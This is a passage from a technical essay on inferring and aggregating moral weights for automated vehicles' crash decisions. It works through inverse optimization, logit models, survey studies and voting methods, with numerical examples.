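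*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes a 2014 study that inferred the weights of several medical criteria in cancer therapy, and those weights led to clinically acceptable treatments. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies inverse optimization to factory planners. These cases support the mathematics, but the experts in them already made such decisions as part of their work, whereas nobody has professional experience of choosing whom a car should hit.

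### Fitting weights to the altruist profile

Evans and colleagues report the choice each of their moral profiles produces in the street case at both speeds. These choices can stand in for the outcomes that a panel or survey would supply. Evans and colleagues did not fit weights to the choices themselves; the weights below are calculated from the harms they published.

Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user unless the vehicle's own passengers face severe danger. It hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s and the wall at 7.5 m/s. Collecting the terms gives four inequalities:

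| Speed | The vehicle should hit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | the pedestrian, not the wall | $11.00p + 1.68c \le 10.18$ |
| 15 m/s | the pedestrian, not the oncoming car | $11.00p - 13.44c \le 4.56$ |
| 7.5 m/s | the wall, not the pedestrian | $3.95p + 1.08c \ge 3.74$ |
| 7.5 m/s | the wall, not the oncoming car | $9.76c \ge 0.78$ |

Suppose both cars have a weight of 1. Comparing the pedestrian with the wall at 15 m/s gives $11.00p \le 8.50$, so the pedestrian's weight $p$ is at most 0.77. The same comparison at 7.5 m/s gives $3.95p \ge 2.66$, so $p$ is at least 0.67. The other two conditions hold easily. The acceptable range is therefore about 0.67 to 0.77.

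If the oncoming car's weight can vary too, the possible weights form a plane, with $c$ along one axis and $p$ along the other. Each inequality rules out everything on one side of a straight line, and the remaining points form a polygon. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of any weighted sum of the unknowns within such a region. Because the region here is bounded, at least one solution is always at a corner. With more than two unknown weights, the region can't be drawn this way, but ordinary software can still search it, even with thousands of inequalities.

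Asking for the smallest and largest $p$ at several values of $c$ gives:

| Oncoming car's weight | Acceptable pedestrian weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.13 to 0.47 |

The largest pedestrian weight in the polygon is 0.87, where the oncoming car's weight is 0.37. Every acceptable pedestrian weight is therefore below the passengers' weight of 1, even though the child on foot ranks first in the hierarchy. Requiring the weights to follow the hierarchy, with $p \ge c \ge 1$, would leave no acceptable weights, because $11.00p + 1.68c$ would be at least 12.68 and it must not exceed 10.18.

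A weight below 1 for the child is odd for a profile called altruism. It comes from the crash at 15 m/s, where the vehicle hits the child under this profile because the passengers are in severe danger. Hitting the child instead of the wall reduces harm to the passengers by 10.18 units and increases harm to the child by 11.00. A vehicle that minimizes total weighted harm will do this only if a unit of harm to the child counts for less than a unit of harm to the passengers. Under the profile, the passengers take priority only at high speed, but because the weight is fixed, it discounts the child's harm at every speed.

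The fit also depends on the flawed harm scale. According to Monfort and Mueller's injury figures, the child's harm at 15 m/s should be about 1.8 times the published value, while the published value at 7.5 m/s is nearly right. With that correction and both cars' weights set to 1, the upper limit on $p$ falls to 0.43 but the lower limit stays at 0.67, so no pedestrian weight fits. The weights can fit only if the oncoming car's weight is at least 2.3.

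### Margins and central points

At the edges of the acceptable range, the desired action ties with another for the smallest total, so the software could choose either. Preference disaggregation prevents this by requiring the preferred option to score better than the alternative by at least a small fixed amount. Greco and colleagues make this amount arbitrarily small, which rules out ties in theory, but a vehicle that estimates harms from noisy sensor readings needs a larger margin.

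With both cars weighted at 1, requiring a margin of 0.1 narrows the range of pedestrian weights from 0.67–0.77 to 0.70–0.76. The largest achievable margin is 0.29, at a pedestrian weight of 0.75. At that weight and a speed of 15 m/s, the totals are 13.52 for hitting the pedestrian and 13.81 for hitting the wall. These differ by only 2%, so a small error in the harm values could reverse the choice.

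A fixed margin is more demanding for slow crashes, whose totals are smaller. The developers could instead require every rejected total to be a certain percentage higher than the desired one, which keeps the inequalities linear. The best percentage margin in this example is 3.9%, at a pedestrian weight of 0.725, which is very close to the midpoint of the range (0.723).

When several weights are unknown, the equivalent of the midpoint is less obvious. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) proposes the "incenter", which is roughly the point furthest from the nearest edge of the region. It also proves that an earlier proposal, the "circumcenter", is computationally intractable.

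Ahuja and Orlin's approach starts with an existing set of parameters and changes it as little as possible. For vehicles, equal weights are a natural starting point. If the developers minimise the sum of the changes, they keep the oncoming car at 1 and lower the pedestrian to 0.77. If they minimise the largest single change, they lower both to 0.80. The approach has some moral appeal, since nobody's claim counts for less than the desired outcomes require. But unless equal weights already fit, the resulting weights are always at the edge of the range, so the developers would have to add a margin.

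None of these methods rules out absurd weights. If the oncoming car's weight is free to vary, the weights with the largest fixed margin for the altruist profile are 5.04 for the oncoming car and zero for the pedestrian. A vehicle with these weights ignores harm to pedestrians, yet it reproduces both desired outcomes with a margin of 1.71. At 7.5 m/s it avoids the child only because aiming at the child carries a one-in-ten chance of straying into the oncoming car.

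The developers could prevent this by limiting each weight to between half and twice the passengers' weight. The margin is then largest when the oncoming car's weight is 2 and the pedestrian's is 0.56. The car's weight is now at its upper limit, so the developers have effectively chosen it by setting that limit. A better remedy is to add another benchmark scenario, for instance one where the harm to the pedestrian changes and the harm to the oncoming car does not.

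Greco and colleagues consider it arbitrary to pick one of the formulas that fit, so they use the whole set. They call a preference strongly established if it holds under every compatible formula, and weakly established if it holds under at least one. Suppose a vehicle must hit either a wall, with a harm of 6 to its passengers, or a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's harm would be 10, the vehicle hits the wall under every acceptable weight, from 0.67 to 0.77. If the harm would be 8, the choice switches at a weight of 0.75, so this is a good case to ask people about next. The software still has to make a single choice in a crash, so somebody must eventually pick a value or decide what the vehicle does when acceptable weights lead to different choices.

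### No weights fit the egoist profile

Threshold egoism protects the vehicle's own passengers unless a higher-ranked road user faces severe danger. It does the opposite of the altruist profile at both speeds, hitting the wall at 15 m/s and the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s. Three of its four comparisons matter here:

$$15.12c \ge 5.62 \qquad \text{(wall, not oncoming car, at 15 m/s)}$$

$$11.00p + 1.68c \ge 10.18 \qquad \text{(wall, not pedestrian, at 15 m/s)}$$

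$$3.95p + 1.08c \le 3.74 \qquad \text{(pedestrian, not wall, at 7.5 m/s)}$$

The comparison with the oncoming car requires $c$ to be at least 0.37. To see what the other two require, multiply the wall-or-pedestrian condition for 15 m/s by 3.95 and the one for 7.5 m/s by 11.00, so that both contain $43.45p$:

$$43.45p + 6.64c \ge 40.21, \qquad 43.45p + 11.88c \le 41.14$$

Subtracting gives $5.24c \le 0.93$, so $c$ is at most 0.18. But $c$ must also be at least 0.37, so no weights reproduce the egoist's choices.

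The developers can still ask how close they can get. They give each comparison $k$ an allowance $s_k$, the amount by which the desired action may lose, and minimise the sum of the allowances:

$$\min \sum_k s_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\,[h_i(b_k) - h_i(a^*_k)] + s_k \ge 0, \quad s_k \ge 0$$

This is also a linear program. If the minimum error is zero, at least one set of weights reproduces every desired outcome. UTA uses much the same idea, with errors for overestimating and underestimating each option.

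For the egoist profile, the minimum is about 0.09, with a weight of 0.37 for the oncoming car and 0.87 for the pedestrian. These weights don't reproduce the desired outcomes, even though 0.09 is small compared with totals of 5 to 14. At 7.5 m/s, hitting the wall has a total of 5.35 and hitting the pedestrian 5.44, so the vehicle hits the wall, which is the wrong outcome. At 15 m/s, all three actions tie at 14.00.

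The minimum also depends on how the developers measure a miss. Keeping the oncoming car at 0.37, they could lower the pedestrian's weight to 0.85, which corrects the choice at 7.5 m/s but makes the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s. The miss is then 0.26 instead of 0.09, so the linear program keeps the higher weight and gets the slower crash wrong. Yet each miss is about 2.5% of the harm that the passengers avoid when the vehicle hits the pedestrian instead of the wall. Adding up raw misses favours getting severe crashes right, which may be sensible, but the developers should choose that deliberately.

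How closely the weights must reproduce the desired outcomes depends on where those outcomes came from. Chan and colleagues distinguish design problems, where someone sets parameters to bring about particular decisions, from estimation problems, where someone infers them from observed behaviour. The fit usually has to be exact in design problems, but some error is normal in estimation problems. Fitting weights to outcomes set by a regulator is a design problem, while fitting them to survey answers is closer to estimation. Evans and colleagues suggest looking for the "best acceptable results", which could apply to either kind of problem.

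### Finding the judgments that conflict

*Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) presents two algorithms that list the smallest groups of judgments whose removal would make the rest consistent. In one example, an eighth condition contradicts the previous seven. The conflict can be resolved by dropping the eighth, or by keeping it and dropping either of two pairs or a group of four. The people who made the judgments choose among these options, because they may prefer to give up two judgments they care little about rather than one that matters to them. A condition can also be relaxed instead of removed.

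For the egoist profile, giving up any one of the three comparisons is enough. The table gives example weights for each option and the crashes that would result.

| Comparison given up | Weights of oncoming car and pedestrian | Vehicle hits at 15 m/s | Vehicle hits at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, not oncoming car, at 15 m/s | 0.1 and 0.915 | Oncoming car | Pedestrian |
| Wall, not pedestrian, at 15 m/s | 1 and 0.6 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
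| Pedestrian, not wall, at 7.5 m/s | 1 and 1 | Wall | Wall |

People can judge these consequences much more easily than three inequalities. A panel would probably reject the top row at once, since harm to the oncoming car's occupants counts a tenth as much as harm to the passengers, and the automated vehicle steers into them at high speed. The bottom row needs only equal weights, so a panel might well conclude that the choice at 7.5 m/s was the mistake. Greco and colleagues also let people say how confident they are in each judgment, which would help a panel decide which judgments to reconsider.

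### What a failed fit can mean

A conflict may mean that a desired outcome is wrong. The easiest errors to spot are those where the chosen action is worse for everyone than a rejected one, since no positive weights can reproduce that choice. For other conflicts, the developers can show people only the judgments that conflict, side by side, and ask them to reconsider. If people change an answer and can say why, the original outcome was probably wrong, but the developers learn little if people change it only because they now know it caused a problem.

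People may instead stand by their answers and point to a difference between the cases that the model has no weight for, such as the pedestrian having crossed against a red light in only one of them. Greco and colleagues list preferences that depend on hidden criteria as one cause of inconsistency. To test this explanation, the developers can present the same crash twice, changing only the suspected feature. If the answers change, the developers can add a weight for that feature or, where the reason is a prohibition, a rule. They should add weights sparingly, because a model with enough weights can fit almost any set of outcomes.

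A missing feature can explain a conflict only if it differs between the conflicting scenarios. The street case has the same child and the same two cars at both speeds, so age, road-user type, blame and the number of people in each vehicle can't explain the egoist's choices. Counting all three passengers separately would triple their column of harms at both speeds, and a weight a third as large would cancel the change.

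The decision rule, a weighted sum, can't represent a threshold such as "protect the passengers unless the child's danger is severe", because doubling every harm in a scenario doubles every weighted total and leaves the vehicle's choice unchanged. Researchers can test whether people apply such a threshold by describing one crash at several levels of severity while keeping the harms in proportion. If people's answers switch at some level, no fixed weights can match them. De Melo and colleagues' first experiment was close to such a test, and participants' choices did shift as the shared risk rose.

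The street case comes close to failing this test for both profiles. When the speed drops from 15 to 7.5 m/s, the harm that the passengers avoid if the vehicle hits the pedestrian instead of the wall falls to 37% of its value at 15 m/s, and the extra harm to the pedestrian falls to 36%. The ratio of the two harms is therefore almost the same at both speeds, yet each profile reverses its choice. The reversal comes from a severity cut-off that Evans and colleagues built into both profiles. If the developers used a survey instead, they would have to infer the cut-off from the answers.

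If people do want a threshold, the developers can switch to UTA, which replaces each weight with a line that bends at fixed points. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) sets out this method. The fit is still a linear program. Greco and colleagues suggest adding bends when nothing fits. One bend is enough for the egoist. Suppose both cars have a weight of 1, and the pedestrian's expected harm counts at 0.6 per unit up to 5 and at 1 per unit above that. At 15 m/s the totals are 13.58 for the wall and 14.71 for the pedestrian, so the vehicle hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s they are 5.20 and 4.91, so it hits the pedestrian. The oncoming car has the highest total at both speeds. The developers would have to justify two more numbers, the second rate and the position of the bend.

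A bend still lets enough harm to the passengers outweigh any harm to the child. If people want an absolute limit, the developers need a veto, which blocks an action however good it is in other respects. *Inferring Electre's veto-related parameters from outranking examples* (Dias and Mousseau, 2006) covers how to infer vetoes from examples for Electre, a family of decision methods. The severity cut-off in a moral profile is a similar parameter, so benchmark scenarios could help set it too.

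Weights can also fit a profile's choices even when the profile contains a threshold. The altruist profile has one, and weights reproduce its choices only because the harm to the oncoming car doesn't shrink in proportion with the other harms. Suppose the oncoming car is an empty automated vehicle and the other harms stay the same. At 7.5 m/s the altruist profile still hits the wall, but with a pedestrian weight of 0.72, near the middle of the acceptable range, the vehicle hits the child because that option has the lowest weighted total (4.37, compared with 4.48 for the empty car and 5.26 for the wall).

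## Estimating weights when people disagree about the outcomes

Suppose 1,000 people judge a benchmark scenario, and 730 want the vehicle to take action A while 270 want B. If every answer becomes an inequality, no weights can satisfy both groups' inequalities. The developers could keep only the majority's answer, but a 51-to-49 split would then constrain the weights as much as a 99-to-1 split. A statistical model avoids this by predicting what share of people will choose each action.

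### The logit model

The usual choice is the logit model. It starts from the same totals as the weighted sum, with a coefficient $\beta_i$ in place of each weight, and turns the difference between two totals into a probability:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[S(B) - S(A)]}}, \qquad S(a) = \sum_i \beta_i\, h_i(a)$$

If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If B's total is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of people choose A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

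The formula can also be used to estimate the coefficients from survey shares, because the difference between the totals equals the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's. In the passenger and cyclist example, action A gives each a harm of 4, and action B gives the passenger 1 and the cyclist 6. If 73% choose A, then $2\beta_c - 3\beta_p = 1$, where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_p$ are the coefficients for the cyclist and the passenger. In a second version, the cyclist's harm under B is 5 and only 27% choose A, so $\beta_c - 3\beta_p = -1$. Solving the two equations gives $\beta_c = 2$ and $\beta_p = 1$, so the cyclist's weight is twice the passenger's. From the majority answers alone, we could conclude only that the ratio of the cyclist's weight to the passenger's is between 1.5 and 3.

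Real surveys have far more scenarios than coefficients, and no coefficients match every share exactly. Software therefore looks for the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If $y_n$ is 1 when answer $n$ was A and 0 when it was B, and $P_n$ is the predicted probability of A, the software maximises

$$\sum_n \bigl[\, y_n \ln P_n + (1 - y_n) \ln (1 - P_n) \,\bigr]$$

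The Bradley–Terry model (1952) uses the same formula but gives each option a single score instead of calculating a total from separate harms. With three or more options, the multinomial logit model gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{-S(a)}$.

### What a coefficient means

A coefficient reflects both how much people care about a harm and how consistently they answer. If respondents in the example had been in a hurry and answered less consistently, the shares for A might have been 62% and 38% instead of 73% and 27%. The coefficients would then be about 1 and 0.5, half their previous size, but the cyclist's weight would still be twice the passenger's. The vehicle therefore uses only the ratios, and comparing raw coefficients from two surveys can be badly misleading.

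The shares themselves also shouldn't be read as weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) warns that if people prefer to help a young patient over an old one with a probability of 0.9, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. In a logit model, 90% means that the two coefficients differ by 2.2. They could be 3.2 and 1, a ratio of 3.2, or 12.2 and 10, a ratio of 1.2.

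A coefficient can depend on which comparisons respondents saw. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a logit model to about 15 million choices between groups of pedestrians from the Moral Machine. The model gave each type of character a fixed coefficient and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. A neural network given the same information predicted held-out answers better once the dataset was large, so the fixed coefficients missed some systematic pattern in the choices. Adding terms for differences between the two groups, such as age or sex, closed much of the gap in accuracy. An old man's coefficient may therefore be lower in a survey that mostly pairs him with children than in one that mostly pairs him with other old people.

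Large samples don't guarantee sensible answers either. In one dilemma that Agrawal and colleagues examined, more than 99% of 649 respondents let the car kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. They attributed this to noise, and both their models predicted the opposite. Careless answers could hardly produce a majority that large, so a fault in the data seems more likely. Treating the majority's choice as an exact inequality, with the four animals weighted above the four people, would have ruined the fit.

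### A single value-of-life scale

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to fit such a model to driving choices. In the study, 105 participants wore headsets and drove a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants chose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and one second in another.

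The main model gave each obstacle one score, its value of life, and predicted choices from the difference between two obstacles' scores. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, and the difference of 0.64 gives a predicted 65.5% chance that a participant saves the boy. The ratio of the two scores is meaningless, because adding 10 to every score would change the ratio but leave all the predictions unchanged. To get weights from these scores, the developers would have to measure them from a zero point, such as the score of an empty lane.

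When people had four seconds to choose, the model predicted 91.6% of the choices it had not been fitted to. A model with a separate coefficient for each of the 153 possible pairings predicted 89.3%, so a single scale was enough. But many of the choices were easy, such as a person against an object, and a third model that gave every individual person the same value was right 91.2% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rank humans above animals and animals above objects, but it provides little evidence about the weights between one person and another. Only five direct comparisons, for example, were between men and women.

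Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three participants whose choices contradicted the model in more than half their trials. These participants may have misunderstood the task, but excluding people for disagreeing with a model makes the model look more accurate.

With one second to choose, accuracy fell to 80.8%. When one lane was empty, participants hit the obstacle in the other lane in 12% of trials, up from 2.8%. The range of the coefficients halved. The narrower range could mean that people in a hurry distinguish less sharply between lives, or only that they press the wrong key more often. Sütfeld and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations.

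Participants with four seconds were also reluctant to change lanes. For two obstacles of equal value, the fitted coefficient of 0.47 implies about a 62% chance of staying in the starting lane. If a survey doesn't vary the starting lane, this reluctance would inflate the estimated weights of whoever was in the other lane.

### From millions of answers to one set of weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build a complete decision system. They fitted a separate model to each person, using a model similar to the logit but based on the normal curve. They then averaged everyone's coefficients into one summary model, because a car can't run a million models in an emergency. When a dilemma arises, the software scores the options with the summary model and picks the one with the highest score.

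They call this a voting system, but they prove that many common voting rules, applied to the summary model's predicted rankings, choose the option with the highest average score. Once the summary exists, the vote therefore makes no difference, and the car in effect applies averaged coefficients.

The system's headline accuracy, 98.2% with two options and 95.1% with ten, is how often the summary model picks the same winner as a vote among the individual models. It doesn't measure how often either agrees with real people, and the individual models are unreliable because each has 23 coefficients fitted to only about 14 answers from one respondent. In a simulation with only ten coefficients, 30 answers from each voter identified the right collective choice 84% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92%.

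Averaging raw coefficients also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. Suppose one person has coefficients of 1 for the passenger and 3 for the cyclist, and another has 4 and 2. The averages are both 2.5, so the cyclist's weight relative to the passenger's is 1. If the second person held the same view but answered less consistently, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the cyclist's weight would be 1.75. The developers can prevent this by putting everyone's coefficients on a common scale before averaging.

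Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with the shortage of answers by assuming that members of a group resemble each other. Their model is a hierarchical Bayesian one, which estimates individuals and their group together. Each person's coefficients $w_i$ come from a normal distribution around a group norm $w^g$:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

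The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how widely members differ on each feature and which preferences are correlated. If someone spared children in all eight of their answers, fitting that person separately would give an infinite coefficient for children. The hierarchical model keeps the estimate reasonable by pulling it toward the group norm.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight answers from each respondent and predicted the other five. Its predictions were better than those of three simpler models, including one that left out individual differences and one that left out the group, and they improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128. In a separate American sample, respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model predicted a nearly even choice, which suggests that it identifies the cases people find difficult.

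The spread $\Sigma^g$ is the most useful output for calibration. A group norm that favours pedestrians deserves more trust if nearly everyone is close to it than if half the group is far away on each side. However, the method pulls the estimated weights of someone with unusual views and few answers towards the norm, so a small dissenting group can look more conventional than it is. Kim and colleagues leave open how to combine the individual estimates into one set of weights for a vehicle.

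### Six attributes and 87 participants

For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) designed a survey for fitting weights. It included degrees of injury, which the Moral Machine lacks. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students aged 18 to 24, and kept 87 after attention checks. Each participant answered 24 of 30 written scenarios, choosing between two actions by the vehicle or no action. The actions differed in six attributes, each with up to four levels. Participants chose inaction in only 3.4% of answers.

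The resulting model has two stages. The first sorts each action by its physical harm into a low group (no injury or a minor one) or a high group (a severe injury or death). If the two actions fall in different groups, the model selects the one in the low group, whatever their other attributes. If they fall in the same group, a multinomial logit model determines the choice, with separate coefficients for each group.

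The main survey does not test the first stage, because no scenario offered one action from each group. Gros and colleagues kept the two groups apart deliberately, because physical harm had dominated everything else in a pilot with ten people and they wanted to learn about the other attributes. The rule is a plausible assumption of the model rather than a finding from the 87 participants.

In the high-harm scenarios, the first fit produced these coefficients. A higher number makes an action more attractive.

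| Attribute | Coefficients by level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury +0.45, death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | full 0, partial −1.40, none −1.89, victim of outside factors −1.47 |
| Victim's age | over 80: 0, 50–70: −0.33, 20–49: −1.77, child −1.30 |
| Vehicle's legality | legal 0, minor offence −1.71, moderate −1.24, severe −1.87 |
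| Environmental harm | minimal 0, low +0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

Only the difference of 1.15 between the numbers for severe injury and death is informative, because these scenarios included no other harms and the fit set neither number to zero. If two actions differ only in this, the model predicts that 76% of people choose the injury over the death. The positive number for severe injury therefore doesn't mean that participants wanted the car to injure people.

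Other results are harder to explain away. In the fitted model, a moderate offence is less bad than a minor one, and killing or injuring a child is less bad than doing the same to a 30-year-old. Adding the coefficients gives the oddest result. Suppose the car can either kill somebody while driving legally, or reduce the death to a severe injury by committing a minor offence, such as briefly entering a bus lane. The total is −0.70 for the death and −1.26 for the injury and offence together, so the model predicts that 64% of people would choose the death. Yet all the participants said that physical harm should always be taken into account, and 21% said that legality should never be.

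The design probably explains this. Only 12 of the 30 scenarios involved high harm, so choices between the two actions supply just 12 shares, too few to determine the table's 14 separate gaps between levels. The rare choices of inaction add little. This is the earlier problem of harms that always change together, and solving it would have required more scenarios, since adding participants would only make the estimates of the same 12 shares more precise.

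Gros and colleagues found absolute correlations above 0.8 between 13 pairs of coefficients in the high-harm model and 30 pairs in the low-harm model. They therefore dropped or merged some levels, which left about 14 coefficients in each model, and report that all had the expected signs.

They also compare the two models and conclude that a victim's lack of responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, with a coefficient of −1.89 against −0.72. Each fit has its own scale, so it is fairer to compare ratios within each model than the raw coefficients. The gap between a fully responsible victim and a blameless one is about as large as the gap between legal driving and a severe offence in the high-harm model, and about half as large in the low-harm model. These ratios still support the conclusion, although they depend on the same shaky coefficients.

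The simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on average. Gros and colleagues divided the answers into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, with accuracy ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%. They left out choices of inaction, so random guessing between the two actions would be right 50% of the time, about 14 percentage points below the models' average.

No single model could have scored 100%, because participants disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for unanimity, was 0.29. At that level of agreement, if the two actions were about equally popular overall, a model that predicted the majority's choice in every scenario would match only about 77% of individual answers. On this rough estimate, the model's score is halfway between guessing and the best possible score. The gap between the model's score and the best possible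 one matters for calibration, because it comes from misjudging what most people want rather than from disagreement among them.

### Two raters and a casualty rule

A different way to use people's choices is to train the driving policy on them. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers of language models also use. Raters compare pairs of actions, a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a reward, and software learns by trial and error to choose actions with high rewards. In their system, the fitted reward counted for 70% of the total and a hand-written safety reward for 30%.

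The study used 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, in which a car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Under a written rule, the correct action in each scenario was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. Two raters from a college population, with no training in ethics, also judged which of two actions was more ethically appropriate. The software learned partly from the raters' judgments, but Mbrice and colleagues graded it against the rule.

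It matched the rule in 42.5% of the test scenarios, or 17 out of 40. Random guessing among three actions would match a third. But swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have matched half of them. Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. (That can't be a score on 40 test scenarios, where each is worth 2.5 points, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.)

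Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software faithfully learned this. The raters may have had those preferences, which would fit other evidence that people dislike swerving into someone. But the software sometimes swerved right and never left, and a moral objection to swerving would apply to both sides. Unless the scenarios made the left side different, a fault in training is a better explanation, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. The low accuracy therefore combines the effects of what the raters wanted and how badly the software learned it. Measuring how often the trained software agreed with the raters would help to separate the two.

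Two raters are enough to show that the method runs, that a reward fitted to people's choices can make a vehicle depart from a written rule, and that some scenarios are ambiguous. But as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show what people in general prefer. If only 30% of a population favours self-sacrifice, two people picked at random will both favour it 9% of the time, and a study of such a pair would find perfect agreement. If the two disagree, there is no majority. Having them judge 2,000 scenarios instead of 200 would improve the estimate of their own preferences but not of the population's. In Gros and colleagues' survey, by comparison, about 70 participants judged each scenario, which would give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points if they were a random sample.

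### What an average conceals

Suppose 60% of people think harm to a cyclist should count half as much as harm to a passenger, and 40% think it should count three times as much. The average weight is 1.5, which nobody holds. In a crash where the vehicle should protect the cyclist if the weight is above 1.2 and the passenger if it is below, a vehicle using the average protects the cyclist, against the wishes of 60% of people.

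The average also depends on whose weight the developers fix at 1. If they fix the cyclist's instead, the same people give the passenger weights of 2 and one-third, with an average of 1.33, which makes the cyclist's weight 0.75 relative to the passenger's. The population now seems to favour passengers instead of cyclists, only because of an arbitrary choice of units. Averaging the logarithms of the weights avoids this problem and gives the cyclist a weight of about 1.02 in both cases, but nobody holds that weight either.

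A pooled logit model also has trouble with such a population. In any scenario where the choice changes at a weight between 0.5 and 3, exactly 40% of people choose the action that protects the cyclist. The model fits this split as noise, which shrinks its coefficients as if everyone had been undecided. To tell firm disagreement from indecision, researchers need several answers from each person and a model that allows for differences between people. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model allows for such differences, as does a latent class model, which sorts respondents into a few groups, each with its own coefficients.

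Minorities tend to lose more than their numbers would suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the averaging in Noothigattu and colleagues' system, using a population with one majority and one minority. They picture each group's coefficients as an arrow, whose direction represents the ratios between them. If the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population and the arrows are an angle $\varphi$ apart, the averaged arrow sides with the minority in this share of the disputed cases:

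$$\frac{1}{\varphi} \arctan \frac{\alpha \sin \varphi}{1 - \alpha + \alpha \cos \varphi}$$

A minority of 30% gets its way in 26% of disputes when the two groups' weight vectors are at right angles, and in only 13% when they are 150° apart. Ethical weights can't produce the 150° case, because vectors with only positive entries are never more than 90° apart. The minority therefore loses only a modest amount of influence under the weighted sum.

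Feffer and colleagues find a more serious problem when people answer strategically. Someone who wants a cyclist's weight of 2 and expects an average of 1.5 has a reason to say 10. In their model, if both groups answer this way and reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Strategic answers seem unlikely in an anonymous student survey, but they are much more likely if a government announces that the results will set the weights for every car on the road, and cycling groups and carmakers urge their supporters to take part.

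### Averaging, voting and separate regional settings

The alternatives to averaging treat the same population very differently:

| Method | Cyclist's weight |
|---|---|
| Average, with the passenger's weight fixed at 1 | 1.5 |
| Average, with the cyclist's weight fixed at 1 | 0.75 |
| Average of the logarithms | 1.02 |
| Majority vote on each scenario | same decisions as 0.5 |
| One person's weights, drawn at random for each crash | 0.5 in 60% of crashes, 3 in 40% |
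| Separate settings, if the two groups live in different regions | 0.5 in one region, 3 in the other |

If people vote on each scenario, the 60% majority wins every time. The results can also conflict when more than one weight is involved. Suppose a third of people put cyclists first, then pedestrians, then passengers. Another third put pedestrians first, then passengers, then cyclists, and the rest put passengers first, then cyclists, then pedestrians. If the harms are equal, two-thirds vote for cyclists over pedestrians, two-thirds for pedestrians over passengers, and two-thirds for passengers over cyclists. No set of weights can reproduce these results, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

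Drawing one person's weights at random is fair to minorities over many crashes and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have long found such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance. The family of a cyclist hurt in a crash would be unlikely to accept that the outcome depended on whose weights the car drew.

Proportional voting rules give minorities their share of influence without a lottery, by favouring voters who have got their way less often in earlier decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested several of these rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted one model for each of 197 countries and used the models as voters in 100 rounds, with options chosen to provoke disagreement. They also trained a combined model on equal numbers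 of answers from every country. It made the same choice as a simple vote, in which the most popular option wins, in 84% of rounds, so pooling the data mostly reproduced the result of the vote instead of blending the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries.

The rules suit a committee that makes a series of decisions better than they suit crashes. Under a proportional rule, whether a car hits the cyclist or the wall could depend on whose preferences prevailed in last week's crash in another city. It doesn't help the person who is hit that people with similar views prevailed earlier. It would be more defensible to apply the rule once, when choosing the desired outcomes for a set of benchmark scenarios. Minorities would then shape some of those outcomes, and every car would follow the same weights.

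Setting weights separately for each region avoids some disagreements because the regions' answers are not combined. Gros and colleagues favour this approach, with national surveys that feed into a shared revision process. It fits with traffic law, which already differs between countries, and each country could exclude weights that its own laws forbid. But the results could be awkward at borders. A car crossing the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl could change how much it protects its passengers halfway across the bridge, and a cyclist on either side might not know which setting applied.

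The benefit of regional settings depends on how much of the disagreement is between regions. Chandak and colleagues had to pick options on which the country models disagreed, because the models mostly agreed on options drawn at random. Differences within a country can be large. Kim and colleagues found clearly different priorities among 99 respondents from Denmark, and the respondents in Gros and colleagues' survey, whose agreement was 0.29, all came from a single campus. A Dutch setting would keep those students' answers from being averaged with answers from Japan or Brazil, but most of the disagreement among the students would remain.

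## Putting the weights into the driving software and testing them

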